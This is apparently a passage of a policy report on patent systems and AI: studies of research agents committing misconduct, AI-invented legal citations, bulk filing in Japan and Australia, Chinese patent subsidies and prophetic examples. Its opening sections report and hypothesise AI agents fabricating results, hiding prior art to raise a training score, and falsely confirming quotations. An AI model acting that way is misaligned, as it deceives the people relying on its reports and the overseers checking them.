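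Training also seems to matter a great deal. Yang and colleagues gave all seven models the same tasks, tools and instructions. Claude 4.6 Sonnet committed outright misconduct in 1 of the 33 tasks, GPT 5.2 in 2 and Kimi 2.5 Pro in 12, so the temptation in the tasks cannot fully explain the misconduct. A company's risk of such misconduct may depend mainly on which model it buys.

### How far the test results apply to patents

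These percentages are not forecasts for patent work, because Yang and colleagues designed tasks with no honest way to finish, whereas an agent with a working invention can write a truthful application. Many of the models in these studies are also much less capable than current ones. Made-up data in an application would be fraud. The hafnium application contains no made-up data, so the finding closest to that case is that agents choose whichever candidate scores best.

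The results on auditing probably apply more directly. Luo and colleagues had an AI auditor check projects for flaws, and half of the projects had the flaw it was looking for. The auditor was right 51% of the time, about chance, when it saw only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also saw the logs and code. A patent examiner also sees only the finished document, not the candidates the agent rejected or its reasons for rejecting them.

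A company may also be slow to notice that its agent has the wrong aim. A false research result can fail when somebody builds on it. But nobody plans to use the hafnium coating, so nothing fails, and the patent grant looks like a success in the company's records.

### An agent that acts on its own initiative

None of these studies describes an agent that sought a patent nobody had asked for. In each, people set a task and the agent behaved well or badly while doing it. An agent that invents sensor readings to complete an assigned report, for example, is still doing the task it was given. An agent trained for a long time to obtain grants might draft applications during unrelated work, but this is speculation for now.

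### Who answers to the patent office

The law holds people responsible for what an agent writes. In proceedings before the board that hears challenges to US patents, the parties and the individuals involved owe "a duty of candor and good faith" to the United States Patent and Trademark Office. Inventors, attorneys and anyone else closely involved in an application owe a similar duty from the first filing. They must disclose any prior art or other information they know of that matters to whether the office should grant the patent. If a court finds that one of them deliberately deceived the office on an important point, the court can refuse to enforce the whole patent, including claims the deception didn't affect.

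An agent makes deliberate deception harder to prove. Suppose the agent finds a thesis that describes the same coating as the patent application, but leaves the thesis out of its search report because omitting such documents raised its score in training. Neither the attorney nor anyone else with a duty to disclose the thesis knows about it, so a rival would struggle to show that anyone meant to deceive.

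The USPTO's main answer is to require signers to check what they submit. Its *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence Based Tools in Practice* (2024) warns that AI output can cause critical misstatements and omissions if people do not verify it thoroughly. According to Foley & Lardner's *U.S. Patent Office Issues Guidance on Use of AI in Legal Proceedings*, anyone who presents a signed paper to the office must have reviewed it.

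In August 2026 the office publicly reprimanded Brian Mitchell, a California patent attorney, over citations that an AI had invented (Nikolaidis 2026, *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order*). Mitchell represented a maker of firearms accessories in a lawsuit over ammunition magazines, and had filed a chart arguing for particular meanings of ten terms in the patents. Law360's *Calif. Atty Caught Using Claim Construction Made Up By AI* reports that 2 of the 48 citations to the patents' descriptions and to the record of their examination were real. Mitchell said he had asked the AI to confirm that the quotations were verbatim, which it did, and had then given the results to a second AI, which made the problem worse.

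Mitchell had asked for real quotations, so the fault did not start with the instructions. It looks more like the training problem, and the second AI failed as a checker. The judge in the lawsuit still indicated that any sanction would probably fall on Mitchell, not the client. The chart was a court filing in an existing dispute, so the office's order shows that it will punish an attorney for unchecked AI output, but not how it would treat an AI-written application. IP Ethics Law's *The Citation Snafu* reports an earlier case, in March 2025, in which the office reprimanded another attorney and required two courses on AI, although it was unclear whether the attorney had used AI.

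The office also disciplines people over very large numbers of applications. The USPTO says that in 2024 it disciplined a human patent agent who was the practitioner of record on about 4,000 applications. A colleague shared responsibility for thousands of applications, and the office ended proceedings in 456 of them. The USPTO has terminated more than 3,800 applications for rule violations since fiscal year 2025 began. Its fraud unit looks for people who represent applicants without authorisation, but a truthful application for a pointless coating breaks no such rule.

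### Which remedies reach which origin

A stricter test for the inventive step would stop the hafnium patent whatever its origin, because the examiner applies the test to the document. The effect of a higher fee depends on the origin. A manager who has to pay another $5,000 may cancel the order, but an agent trained on predicted grants will not respond to a fee that doesn't affect its score. In that case, the fee helps only if somebody at the company sees the bill and asks what the patent is for.

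Penalties for the signer give attorneys a reason to check applications, which can catch invented data and missing prior art, including errors that began in the agent's training. The penalties do not deter a manager from ordering an application that is truthful but useless.

Developers can correct a badly trained agent by replacing the judge, or by regularly comparing the judge's scores with those of attorneys and customers. Companies have good reason to demand this unless they want the useless patents they are paying for, in which case a better-trained agent might carry out their order more competently. A developer could train the agent to question patent applications with no apparent use, but the company could then switch to a different agent.

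A company can prevent an agent from filing on its own initiative by keeping it out of the company's filing account and having a person approve each application. Approval takes little time when there are ten applications a year, but a person who has to approve 4,000 is unlikely to read them all.

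## Bulk filing with AI in the records of patent offices

Patent offices record who files an application, when, and in what technical field. They do not normally record whether a person or an AI system had the idea or wrote the text, so it is hard to tell how much AI has contributed to bulk filing, the practice of filing far more applications than the applicant's own research would explain. Filings in Japan and Australia have jumped since AI systems that can draft an application became cheap, but the evidence that AI caused the jumps is mostly circumstantial.

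### SoftBank's applications in Japan

The clearest case of bulk filing by a named company is SoftBank Group, a Japanese telecommunications and investment group. Sonoda & Kobayashi (2026), a Tokyo law firm, counted 252 published SoftBank applications in Japan in 2023 and 10,600 in 2025. The 2026 count had reached 18,315 by August. Toyota, the largest applicant in 2024, had 5,825 that year.

About 88% of SoftBank's recent applications belong to an international patent class for computer systems used in administration, commerce, finance and management. Japan grants patents on business ideas that a computer carries out, such as a program that plans a shop's staff rota, but not on business ideas alone. AI can make such applications especially cheap to prepare, since they need no laboratory work.

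The office publishes applications 18 months after filing, so most of those published in 2025 were filed between mid-2023 and mid-2024. SoftBank therefore began filing in bulk within about a year of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. AI models could then suggest ideas and write them up, but they were much weaker than today's research agents.

The Japan Patent Office's *令和７年度簡易型技術動向調査「ビジネス関連発明」調査報告書*, a survey of business-method patent applications, covers filings up to 2023. SoftBank filed 1,141 applications with a business method as their main feature from 2015 to 2019, and 9,317 from 2020 to 2023. NEC was second in the later period, with 1,567. Such filings by all applicants rose from 9,620 in 2022 to 17,122 in 2023, and the office thinks the spread of generative AI caused the increase. But SoftBank may account for most of it. If the company kept to its earlier pace of about 230 a year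 through 2022, it filed about 8,600 in 2023, and all other applicants together filed slightly fewer than in 2022.

It is unclear how SoftBank used AI to produce these applications. Sonoda & Kobayashi suggest a link with the company's heavy investment in AI, but that investment doesn't show that the company used AI to write patents. SoftBank runs contests to collect ideas. SoftBank (2025) describes one for its own employees on using generative AI. Another, for students in Japan, ran from August to October 2025, offered a first prize of 10 million yen and let each person enter as many ideas as they liked.

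Under SoftBank's published terms for the student contest, entrants transferred all new intellectual property rights in their ideas to SoftBank Group. The company may file patent applications on the ideas and add further examples to them, and the student does not review the text. If SoftBank later licenses or sells a patent, the student gets one-third of the income after costs. Students could consult AI but could not submit an entry that simply reused its output. This rule helps ensure that each application has a human inventor. SoftBank may use generative AI to summarise and provisionally score entries, but the terms do not cover how its staff write the applications.

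The student contest shows how a company could file in bulk without a research agent, by collecting ideas from thousands of people and using AI only to draft the applications. The contest cannot explain the figures above, because the office would not normally publish an application based on it before February 2027.

### Whether SoftBank wants the patents

SoftBank may have filed many of the applications defensively. A published application becomes prior art, so it can stop a rival from patenting the same idea even if SoftBank never gets a patent. This is fairly cheap in Japan because the patent office examines an application only if somebody requests examination within three years and pays a further fee. An applicant can file 10,000 applications, wait to see which ideas matter and let the rest lapse.

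SoftBank's lack of interest in foreign protection fits this explanation. The Japan Patent Office's survey ranks SoftBank third in the world by business-method patent families for 2020 to 2023, with 9,686. SoftBank is not among the top ten for families that extend beyond one country, where the tenth company had 587. So at most about 6% of SoftBank's families were international, although the data for 2022 and 2023 may be incomplete. If SoftBank had expected to make a lot of money from these inventions, it would probably have filed more of them abroad.

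However, the student contest's terms mention "obtaining strong patent rights" and set out how to divide licensing income. SoftBank evidently wants to be able to enforce or sell some of its patents. It may be using the same applications for both purposes.

Neither the survey nor the law firm gives a grant rate for SoftBank. The Japan Patent Office's *JPO Status Report 2026* (2026) lists the ten Japanese companies that received the most patents in 2025. SoftBank is not among them, so it received at most 1,296, the number granted to the company in tenth place. That is far fewer than the 10,600 published applications, but many of those may still be waiting for examination.

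Among all business-method applications filed in 2023, 86% of those granted or refused after a request for examination had become patents. But the office had decided only 3,677 of the 17,122 applications by then. Applicants probably request examination first for the inventions they care about most, so the grant rate for the rest could be much lower.

In an earlier boom, Japanese filings with a business method as their main feature rose from 2,511 in 1999 to 11,540 in 2000, after a US court opened the way to business-method patents in 1998. Only 834 of the applications from 2000 became patents, a grant rate of 13% by the same measure. People wrote all of those applications, so a surge on this scale does not require AI. Examiners seem to have coped reasonably well with the poor ones.

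### Patents about AI and patents written with AI

SoftBank also ranked first among owners of generative AI patents in WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, part of a July 2026 report. The company had 2,985 patent families, almost all filed in 2023 and published in 2025. The Chinese company Tencent ranked second with 2,702, according to IPWatchdog's *China Figures Prominently in WIPO Report Showing Generative AI Patent Activity Tripling* (2026).

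This ranking counts patents about generative AI, regardless of who or what wrote them. It would include an engineer's patent on a faster way to train a chatbot, even if the engineer wrote the application without AI, but not a patent on a battery coating that a research agent discovered and wrote up.

News and industry reports often confuse patent applications about AI with applications written with AI. MaxVal's *2025 Patent Publication Trends*, from a company that sells patent services, credits SoftBank with more than 10,000 "AI patents". But WIPO's 2,985 families would be only about 28% of SoftBank's 10,600 published applications in 2025. The Japan Patent Office likewise classed 26% of SoftBank's business-method filings from 2020 to 2023 as related to AI. The rest are about other subjects, though AI may have helped to write any of them.

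Even counts of patents about AI differ widely. IPWatchdog's *Global AI Patent Grants Top 100,000 for First Time* (2026) reports that the data company IFI CLAIMS counted 209,518 applications and 107,279 grants worldwide in 2025. WIPO counted more than 435,000 published AI patent families that year. Since one family can contain several applications, WIPO must be using a much broader definition of AI. Neither count measures how many patents AI systems invented or drafted. The counts are also a poor guide to who leads in AI, as OpenAI had only 35 patent filings worldwide in late 2025.

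Rankings like WIPO's can reward bulk filing. WIPO calls SoftBank the "single largest patent holder" in generative AI, but the ranking counts a patent family once it is published, even if no examiner has looked at it. A company wanting to look like a leader in AI could move up the ranking by filing thousands of applications and never requesting examination. There is no evidence that SoftBank filed for this reason.

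### Japan's surge in December 2025

According to the Japan Patent Office's *Preliminary Statistical Data on Filing Applications and Requests* (2026), the office received 30,507 patent applications in November 2025 and 82,188 in December. It received 358,313 in the whole year, up from 306,855 in 2024. The entire increase came in December, as the office received about 276,000 applications in the other eleven months of both years.

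Judging by the published statistics, Japanese companies and individuals filed almost all of the additional applications. Applications through the international route fell slightly in 2025, while those filed directly in Japan rose from 233,967 to 286,306. The EU-Japan Centre found only a slight increase in applications from abroad, so the surge was almost entirely domestic. Japanese universities cannot be responsible, because they have filed between 7,000 and 7,700 applications in each of the last ten years.

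The patent office's status report does not say who filed them, and neither does *Japan Patent Office Publishes Its Yearly Status Report for 2026* (2026), in which the law firm Jones Day calls the surge "unusual". SoftBank may have filed most of them, since it was already filing in bulk and its student contest had closed in October. Another company may have copied SoftBank's approach, or many applicants may have hurried to file before the end of the year for an unrelated reason. Because of the 18-month delay, most of the applications from December 2025 will not become public until June 2027.

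The surge in filings has not yet led to more requests for examination. These fell from 228,456 in 2024 to 223,235 in 2025. In January 2026 the Japan Patent Office (2026) received 17,861, 6% fewer than a year earlier. Applicants have until December 2028 to request examination of the applications filed in December 2025. They have requested it for about 78% of the applications filed in 2022. If they do the same for the roughly 51,600 extra applications from that December, examiners will have about 40,000 more to examine, or 18% of a normal year's requests. If the extra applications are mainly defensive, applicants may request examination for very few of them.

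### Australians who file for themselves

In Australia, the increase comes from people and small companies that file without an attorney. They mostly file provisional applications, which secure a filing date for A$100. The office does not examine these applications, and they lapse unless the applicant files a full application within twelve months.

People without an attorney filed 2,563 provisional patent applications in Australia from January to October 2025, compared with 993 in the same months of 2024, according to *Are Patent Offices Being Inundated with Low-Quality AI-Generated 'Slopplications'?* (2025), a post on Mark Summerfield's blog Patentology. Attorneys filed 2,416, slightly fewer than the year before. This was the first time in the thirty years Summerfield checked that self-filers had filed more than attorneys.

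More than four-fifths of the self-filed applications came from people and companies that had not appeared on any application since 2010. The four most active individuals filed 48, 25, 24 and 22 applications. Judging by the titles, the most active individuals' applications cover a wide mix of subjects. AI, quantum technology, security and energy are all common, and some applications combine them. The companies' applications are more coherent, and three of the most active companies seem to be working on digital afterlives, nutrition and pharmaceuticals respectively.

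Summerfield infers that AI is responsible because no other plausible explanation comes to mind for such a sudden jump after years of stable numbers. The inference is reasonable, since someone who had never filed before is unlikely to write 48 applications in ten months without help, and the mixture of fashionable subjects looks like chatbot output. But ChatGPT had been available for two years before the jump, so AI's availability alone does not explain the timing. Perhaps the tools had to improve first, or amateur inventors needed time to hear about them.

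Nobody has used the applications themselves to confirm the inference. Provisional applications stay secret unless the applicant goes on to file a full one. Summerfield looked for signs of AI drafting in full applications from the past year and found none, but most of the self-filed ones were not yet public. Even if AI wrote the applications, people may have come up with the ideas.

The harm so far is probably small. In 2017 Summerfield found that over 90% of self-filed provisional applications led to no further action. If that remains true, about 250 of the 2,563 will become full applications, less than 1% of those Australia receives each year. Most of these applicants do not seem to be gaming the system, since they get no patent and lose their fees. They look more like the applicants with poor judgment described earlier, who file every idea they have once applications are cheap enough. The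 main victim is a person who has spent A$4,800 on 48 applications that lapse.

Summerfield predicts that experienced companies will cause more trouble, for instance by using AI to surround one invention with many patents, but gives only one example, SoftBank.

### Totals for the United States and the world

So far, the total number of patent applications is not rising quickly in most countries, which suggests that AI has not yet made bulk filing common.

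| Count | Change in 2025 | When applicants filed |
|---|---|---|
| Japan Patent Office, applications received | +17% | January to December 2025 |
| USPTO, new filings | +2% | October 2024 to September 2025 |
| IFI CLAIMS, US applications | −9% | Mostly mid-2023 to mid-2024 |
| Patentology, full applications in Australia | −0.4% | January to December 2025 |
| MaxVal, publications worldwide | +1.3% | Mostly mid-2023 to mid-2024 |

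The two US figures can both be right because they cover almost entirely different periods. The USPTO counts applications as they arrive, over a fiscal year that ends in September. The 9% fall comes from IFI CLAIMS's *U.S. Patent Applications Decrease Dramatically One Year After Reaching Record High* (2026), which is based on published applications, and publication lags far behind filing. The IFI CLAIMS count also excludes provisional applications, the kind that surged in Australia, and applications whose owners have asked the office not to publish them. US law allows such requests from applicants who do not file abroad.

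The USPTO's figure is the better guide to AI's recent effects, and it shows only slow growth. But the total could grow slowly even if AI use were widespread. The United States received 608,876 applications in 2025, according to the IP5 Offices' *Key IP5 Statistical Indicators 2025* (2026), a summary from the world's five largest patent offices. Summerfield guesses that tens of thousands of poor AI-written applications are reaching the USPTO. If 20,000 arrived while other filings fell by 8,000, the total would rise by only 2%. Many attorneys may also be using AI to write the same number of applications in less time, which would not change the total.

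Counts from part of a year can also mislead. Summerfield's figures for January to October 2025 showed full applications in Australia down by almost 10%. Patentology's *Patent Filing Trends in 2025 Show Impact of AI* (2026) put the fall for the full year at only 0.4%. The rise in self-filed provisional applications is much too large to disappear in full-year figures.

The totals rule out a general flood of applications before the end of 2025. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a tenfold fall in cost raised filings about twentyfold. SoftBank's published applications rose by more than that, but no country's total has risen nearly as much. Most companies may not have seen a reason to file more, or their costs may have fallen by much less than in the example. The newest agents are also too recent to have affected these figures much.

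### What would show gaming

An application is only a request for a patent, so the number of filings cannot show gaming.

Suppose two companies each file 10,000 applications on software for running shops. The first requests examination for 300 of them and lets the others lapse after publication, so it has mainly used the patent office to publish its inventions. The second requests examination for 8,000 and gets 6,000 patents. It uses 20 of the patented inventions and demands licence fees from small shops under the other patents. The second company seems much more likely to be gaming the system, but both look the same in any count of applications filed.

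The most useful data would therefore track each applicant's filings through to their outcomes. Researchers would need to know how many applications the applicant asked the office to examine, how many became patents, and how broad the granted claims were. Renewal payments would show which patents the owner thought worth keeping. Products, licences and lawsuits would show how the owner used them, although many licences are secret.

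Researchers would also have to judge the inventions. They could compare the company's claims with each other, because 6,000 patents that cover 40 ideas with small variations would be suspicious. They could give engineers a random sample of the patents, without naming the owner, and ask whether each invention solves a problem that anyone has. It would be harder to find out whether an invention would have appeared without a patent, but the engineers could at least say whether others were close to inventing it.

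The best evidence that AI was responsible would be the company's own records of who proposed each idea and who wrote the text. Without them, researchers could compare companies that adopted AI drafting tools early with similar companies that adopted them later. If filings rose at each company soon after it adopted the tools, and the share that became useful products fell, AI would be the likely cause. A large number of filings would not be enough evidence on its own, because State Grid, China's main electricity network company, produced 11,714 business-method patent families from 2015 to 2019, before AI could write a competent application.

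Some of this work could start after the end of December 2026, when SoftBank's three years to request examination of its 2023 applications run out. Anyone with access to Japan's patent records could then count how many of those applications the company tried to turn into patents.

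## Subsidies and tax breaks tied to patent counts: China's experience

From 1999, local governments in China paid companies, universities and individuals to apply for patents. Owning enough patents also helped companies qualify for a national tax cut. People responded to these incentives long before AI could write a patent application, and their response is the closest thing we have to a large test of what applicants do when filing one more application suddenly costs less or pays more.

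### What one more application was worth

By 2007, 29 of 30 Chinese provinces had a patent subsidy programme (Dang and Motohashi, 2015, *Patent statistics*). Some governments paid the fee for filing an application, and some paid the separate fee for having it examined, which an applicant can put off for up to three years. Others paid a reward once the office granted the patent, from 500 yuan in Hebei to 15,000 yuan (about $2,300 at 2021 exchange rates) in Tibet. Applicants kept the filing and examination subsidies even if the examiner refused the patent.

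A filing subsidy lowers how much a patent must be worth before a company will apply for it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an application costs 6,000 yuan and has a 50% chance of success. A company that files only when the expected value exceeds the cost needs the patent to be worth more than 12,000 yuan. A filing subsidy of 3,000 yuan halves that threshold to 6,000. A subsidy of 7,000 yuan exceeds the cost of applying, so even a hopeless application is profitable.

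Suppose the company instead receives 8,000 yuan only if the patent is granted. Applying for a worthless patent with a 50% chance of success brings in 4,000 yuan on average and costs 6,000, so the company doesn't file. But if it narrows the claim until the chance reaches 80%, the expected reward rises to 6,400 yuan and filing becomes profitable.

Some subsidies exceeded the filing fees. Mondaq's *Ending Patent Subsidies in China* describes a cottage industry of patent agencies that helped people file patent applications to collect the subsidies.

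### More patents and narrower claims

Dang and Motohashi matched patent records with a national survey of industrial companies. They looked only at invention patents, the kind Chinese examiners check in full. Their first dataset covers 9,969 companies that reported research spending, of which 1,419 had applied for at least one invention patent between 1999 and 2008. From these they estimated how a company's patenting depends on its research spending and on local subsidies, then simulated 86 companies with and without the subsidies.

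In an author manuscript of the paper, subsidies raised a typical company's patent applications in 2008 by 23% and its granted patents by 26%. In the abstract of the published version, the increase in patent counts is more than 30%. Even without subsidies, the simulated companies filed more each year because their research spending was growing.

Grants rose as much as applications, which is surprising because one would expect examiners to refuse many of the extra applications. Dang and Motohashi looked for an explanation in a second dataset of 60,244 applications, which leaves out the twelve largest applicants. They counted the nouns in each main claim, because each added noun usually adds a condition that narrows the claim. For example, a claim to an electrode with an oxide layer covers more than a claim to an electrode with an oxide layer, a polymer binder and a copper backing. Where governments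 paid when a patent was granted, the claims had more nouns. Narrower claims are easier for examiners to allow, but also for competitors to avoid.

Of the other two subsidies, the one for filing fees lowered the share of applications that became patents, while the one for examination fees raised it overall. The increase apparently came from companies going ahead with applications they would otherwise have dropped, which also made more work for examiners.

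The evidence that subsidies narrowed patent claims is weaker than the evidence that they raised patent counts. When Dang and Motohashi split the companies by ownership, the narrowing was statistically significant only for foreign-funded companies, the group they had expected to respond least to local subsidies.

### A tax cut with a threshold

The tax cut came from a national programme called InnoCom. Since a reform in 2008, a company that qualifies as high-tech has paid 15% tax on its profits instead of 25%. To qualify, a company had to spend at least 6% of its sales on research if it sold less than 50 million yuan a year, 4% if it sold between 50 and 200 million, and 3% if it sold more.

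A company with sales of 100 million yuan, profits of 10 million and research spending of 3.9 million would reach the 4% threshold by reporting another 100,000 yuan of research, and would save about a million yuan in tax. It could do this by spending more on research or by relabelling 100,000 yuan of travel and office costs as research.

In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) examined the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually many companies reported research spending right at the threshold for their size. The behavior of large foreign-owned companies suggests that the tax cut caused this clustering. They had low tax rates of their own before 2008 and did not cluster at the old 5% threshold, but they clustered at 3% after the reform took those rates away.

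Chinese accounts list research under administrative expenses, so Chen and colleagues looked for relabelling in the other expenses in that category. These dropped abruptly at each threshold. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research spending they needed to reach the threshold. Using a model fitted to these patterns, Chen and colleagues estimate that 24.2% of reported research spending was relabelled. They acknowledge that part of the drop could have come from companies actually moving money into research or keeping better accounts of it.

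The remaining three-quarters or so was real research. In the same model, doubling a company's real research raises its productivity by 9%. Knowledge also spreads between companies, and Chen and colleagues calculate that society would break even on the tax cut if, through this effect, doubling average research across the economy raised each company's productivity by 6.9%. Other studies often find a larger effect. The programme may therefore have been worthwhile even though companies gamed it on a large scale.

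Companies also needed points for intellectual property. Wei, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Losses from Trade*, studied how officials in one large city scored applicants. A company needed 70 points out of 100, and up to 30 came from its patents and similar rights. One invention patent earned the top grade, and so did six lesser rights, such as design patents or utility models. A utility model is a simpler kind of patent that the Chinese office used to grant without a full examination. A seventh utility model did not raise a company's score, but the sixth could qualify it for a tax cut worth an average of 620,000 yuan a year.

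The officials gave companies more points for having more patents, but no extra points for patents that others later cited or that the owner kept renewing. Patents bought from someone else counted as much as a company's own. Trade in patents rose by 18% after 2008, and some of the growth came from low-quality patents that outsiders sold to companies competing for the tax cut. In a later version, *Mild Government Failure* (2023), Wei and colleagues put the return on the programme at −19.7%. They estimate that it would have been +7.8% if officials could have judged the quality of patents in addition to counting them.

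This result looks much worse than the one from Chen and colleagues, but it covers only patents in a single city. Chen and colleagues studied research spending across the country and asked how much spillover would justify the cost. Together, the two studies suggest that the spending test, which came with audits, did more good than the patent count.

### A study that found better patents

Wu, Lin and Wu reached a more favourable conclusion about local subsidies in *China's Patent Subsidy Policy and its Impacts on Invention and Patent Quality*. Using provincial data from 1995 to 2010, they found that the quality of Chinese patents had not declined during the boom, and that subsidies significantly improved patents' technological quality but had no significant effect on their economic quality.

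This can be true even if many companies filed patents for the money. A subsidy may let a small company with a good invention afford its first patent, and enough such patents could raise a province's average. But provinces that introduced subsidies may have been improving for other reasons, so a rise in their averages may not be due to the subsidies. Dang and Motohashi found that richer provinces were more likely to subsidise the application stage.

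Other evidence points to lower quality. A study described on the website China IPR found that patents filed near the end of the year later received fewer citations, as we would expect if people were hurrying to meet annual targets. There is strong evidence that subsidies raised the number of patents and mixed evidence that they lowered average quality. But neither Wu and colleagues nor Dang and Motohashi give much reason to think that the extra patents were commercially valuable.

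### How China tried to repair the system

China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), has had rules against "abnormal" applications since 2007, according to China Justice Observer's *China Laws Portal*. Local governments went on paying people to file despite the rules. In its *Notice of the China National Intellectual Property Administration* (2021), CNIPA complained that some local governments "blindly pursue quantitative indicators" and told them to end subsidies for applications.

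AFD China's *China to End All Patent Subsidies* gives June 2021 as the deadline for ending subsidies for patent applications. Until 2025, governments could still reimburse up to half of the official fees for an invention patent after it was granted. Xinhua's *China to end patent subsidies by 2025* (2022) reports that governments had to cut the remaining aid by at least 25 percentage points a year. But National Law Review's *China's Sanya City Issues New Patent Subsidy Measures* (2021) reports that in November 2021 the city of Sanya announced new payments of up to 5,000 yuan for each domestic invention patent granted.

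CNIPA also tightened the rules on abnormal applications from January 2024. China IP Law Update's *China Updates Regulations Against Applying for Abnormal Patent Applications* (2023) lists eight kinds, including applications with fabricated data and sets of nearly identical inventions. Two others matter more for research agents, namely applications whose content is mainly "randomly generated through computer technologies" and batches of applications from someone who has done no real research and cannot give a reasonable explanation.

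Offenders can be fined up to 100,000 yuan and lose fee discounts and subsidies. CNIPA also removes abnormal applications from its statistics, so local governments can't use them to raise their counts. It identified almost a million in 2022. Abnormal applications made up roughly 10% of filings in 2025, according to China IP Law Update's *CNIPA Releases 2025 Statistics* (2026).

The table shows how the counts changed in the year set as the deadline for ending the subsidies. The application figures come from China IP Law Update's *China 2025 Patent Filing Trends* and cover only applicants in China.

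| Count | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention patent applications | 1,672,001 | 1,774,890 | +6.2% |
| Utility model applications | 3,178,314 | 2,643,090 | −16.8% |
| Invention patents granted | 1,044,777 | 971,930 | −7.0% |
| Utility models granted | 2,009,657 | 1,461,369 | −27.3% |

Utility models fell the most, but we can't attribute the drop to the end of subsidies alone, because CNIPA had also begun to examine them more thoroughly. Invention patent applications kept rising and were 32% higher in 2025 than in 2020. Growing research budgets could explain that rise, as could applicants switching from utility models to invention patents.

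CNIPA's own measure of patent quality has improved slightly. Its *Chinese Mainland Reaches 2.29 mln High-Value Invention Patents in IP Quality Pursuit* reports that "high-value" patents made up 43.1% of valid invention patents in 2025, up 2.9 percentage points from 2020. CNIPA chose the definition and has an interest in a rising figure. If local governments start to target this share as they targeted patent counts, it will become less informative too.

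In March 2026 the office also warned that drafting applications with AI agents such as OpenClaw could leak inventions, introduce made-up content and lead to dishonest filings, according to National Law Review's *CNIPA Warns Against Using AI Agents Including OpenClaw* (2026).

### A stricter test for trademarks

China has a similar problem with trademarks, the names and signs that identify a product's maker. *China's Revised Trademark Law Brings Trademark Registration Back to Institutional Foundations* (China IP News, 2026) reports that some people with no business premises have collected hundreds of trademarks. Under a revised law that takes effect on 1 January 2027, the trademark office must reject an application if the applicant does not intend to use the mark and the filing clearly exceeds normal business needs.

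The old law also required bad faith, which is hard to prove. It is easier for the office to compare the number of filings with the size of the business. *China's 2026 Trademark Law revision* (Xu, 2026) describes fines of up to 100,000 yuan for applicants whose bad-faith filings cause harm, and liability for agencies that knew or should have known. The office will also be able to cancel marks on its own initiative if they have gone unused for three years, although Sonoda & Kobayashi do not expect large-scale cancellations.

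A volume-based test can miss small offenders. Loeb & Loeb's *China's 2026 Trademark Law Revision* (2026) notes that under the current rules, someone who copies only three to five brands may not clearly exceed normal needs. Such a test can also catch honest companies that register extra marks to protect their own brand. Xu expects the new wording to reduce that risk, while Loeb & Loeb consider it unclear.

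Patent offices would find it harder to ask about intended use, because a new drug can take a decade to reach patients and a university may never make anything it patents. The offices could ask whether an applicant's research explains its filings, which is already a test under the rules on abnormal applications. But a company with a research agent could submit logs of ten thousand simulations, which are real research of a sort and not random, so the test works best against applicants who do no research at all.

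### What carries over to applications made by AI

A subsidy of 3,000 yuan and an AI system that saves 3,000 yuan of labour have the same effect on the decision to file, so China's figures give a rough idea of how applicants respond to lower costs. A rise of a quarter or a third is far below the twentyfold rise in the earlier invented example. But Dang and Motohashi studied mostly large companies and say their estimate may be too low. They cite an earlier study of provinces that found a 60% increase in applications. The subsidies also mainly covered fees, so companies still had to pay for research and drafting. Now that AI reduces those costs, a government that subsidised fees would remove most of the remaining cost of applying.

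A subsidy can also push the cost of filing below zero, which AI cannot do. People could then profit from a patent that nobody would ever use or fear. Without a subsidy, the owner can only hope to recover the fee by using the patent, selling it or threatening someone with it.

Patents filed to collect subsidies probably do a different kind of harm from patents filed to deter rivals. Once the subsidy arrives, its recipient has little reason to renew a worthless patent or sue anyone over it, so the main harms are wasted public money, wasted examiners' time and misleading statistics. A company that uses AI to obtain patents its rivals will fear has good reason to keep them in force, so a smaller number of them could do more damage. Governments can also stop paying a subsidy, as China planned to do, but they cannot reverse the fall in drafting costs that AI brings.

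Companies that earned a reward for each granted patent apparently learned to write narrower claims. This lesson seems to apply most directly to research agents, because a developer who trains an agent on predicted grants gives it the same incentive. Agents could also be used to game tax cuts that depend on a patent count. A Chinese company that was short of six utility models used to have to invent or buy them. An agent could draft six in an afternoon, and if the patent office granted them, an official who only counts patents would give the company full marks.

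## Claims to untested inventions and prior art written by machines

An agent can draft six patent applications in an afternoon partly because nobody has to build the inventions first. US patent law requires a written description that a skilled person could follow. Prior art is mostly text too, so a published paragraph can prevent everyone from patenting an idea, even one that nobody has tried. Language models have made both almost free to produce. A company could use them to claim thousands of inventions it has never tested, and an opponent of patents could use them to publish ideas in bulk so that nobody can patent them.

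### Experiments that never happened

Most early US patents covered machines. An engineer who sees a drawing of a pump can usually predict how the pump will run, so a good description came to count as proof of invention, even without a working model. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) traces how this rule spread to chemistry in the early twentieth century. A drawing of a molecule doesn't show how to make it or what it is good for, so applicants began to include descriptions of experiments, called examples. Supporters of this extension argued that if an inventor could patent a machine without building it, a chemist should be able to describe an experiment without running it. Few people objected, although chemical reactions are much harder to predict than the workings of a pump.

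A prophetic example describes an experiment that the applicant has not carried out and the results the applicant expects. US rules require the present or future tense for prophetic examples and the past tense for real ones. A patent on Botox as a painkiller reports in the past tense that injections relieved pain in rats. It then describes, in the present tense, a fictional 46-year-old woman with an arthritic shoulder whose pain "is substantially alleviated" within a week of treatment. A prophetic example in another patent describes a plant extract shrinking a man's pancreatic tumour, although real experiments had found the substance extremely toxic.

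An applicant who reports an invented result in the past tense can lose the whole patent, because courts may treat this as deceiving the patent office. Reporting the same result in the present tense is legal. In 1981, soon after a court criticised the practice, the USPTO told applicants to indicate which experiments they had actually run, and noted that examiners had little or no means of checking. Nine months later it withdrew most of this instruction but kept the rule about tenses.

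Letting people file early can help them pay for testing. A small company with a promising molecule may need millions of dollars for tests, and investors may not provide the money unless the company already has a patent. Rai, in *The Reliability Response to Patent Law's AI Challenges*, cites research in which patents helped startups raise venture capital. But early patents can also reward speculators who file while more careful researchers are still testing.

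### How common prophetic examples are

Freilich used a computer program based on the rule about tenses to count prophetic examples in 2.2 million US patents and applications in chemistry and biology, published between 1976 and 2017. These contained 12.3 million examples. In granted patents, 17% of the examples were prophetic. Of the granted patents with a separate section for examples, 24% mixed real and prophetic ones and another 6% had only prophetic ones. A patent agent checked 100 examples by hand and found that the program had misclassified nine. Six of these were prophetic examples counted as real, so the true share of prophetic examples may be slightly higher.

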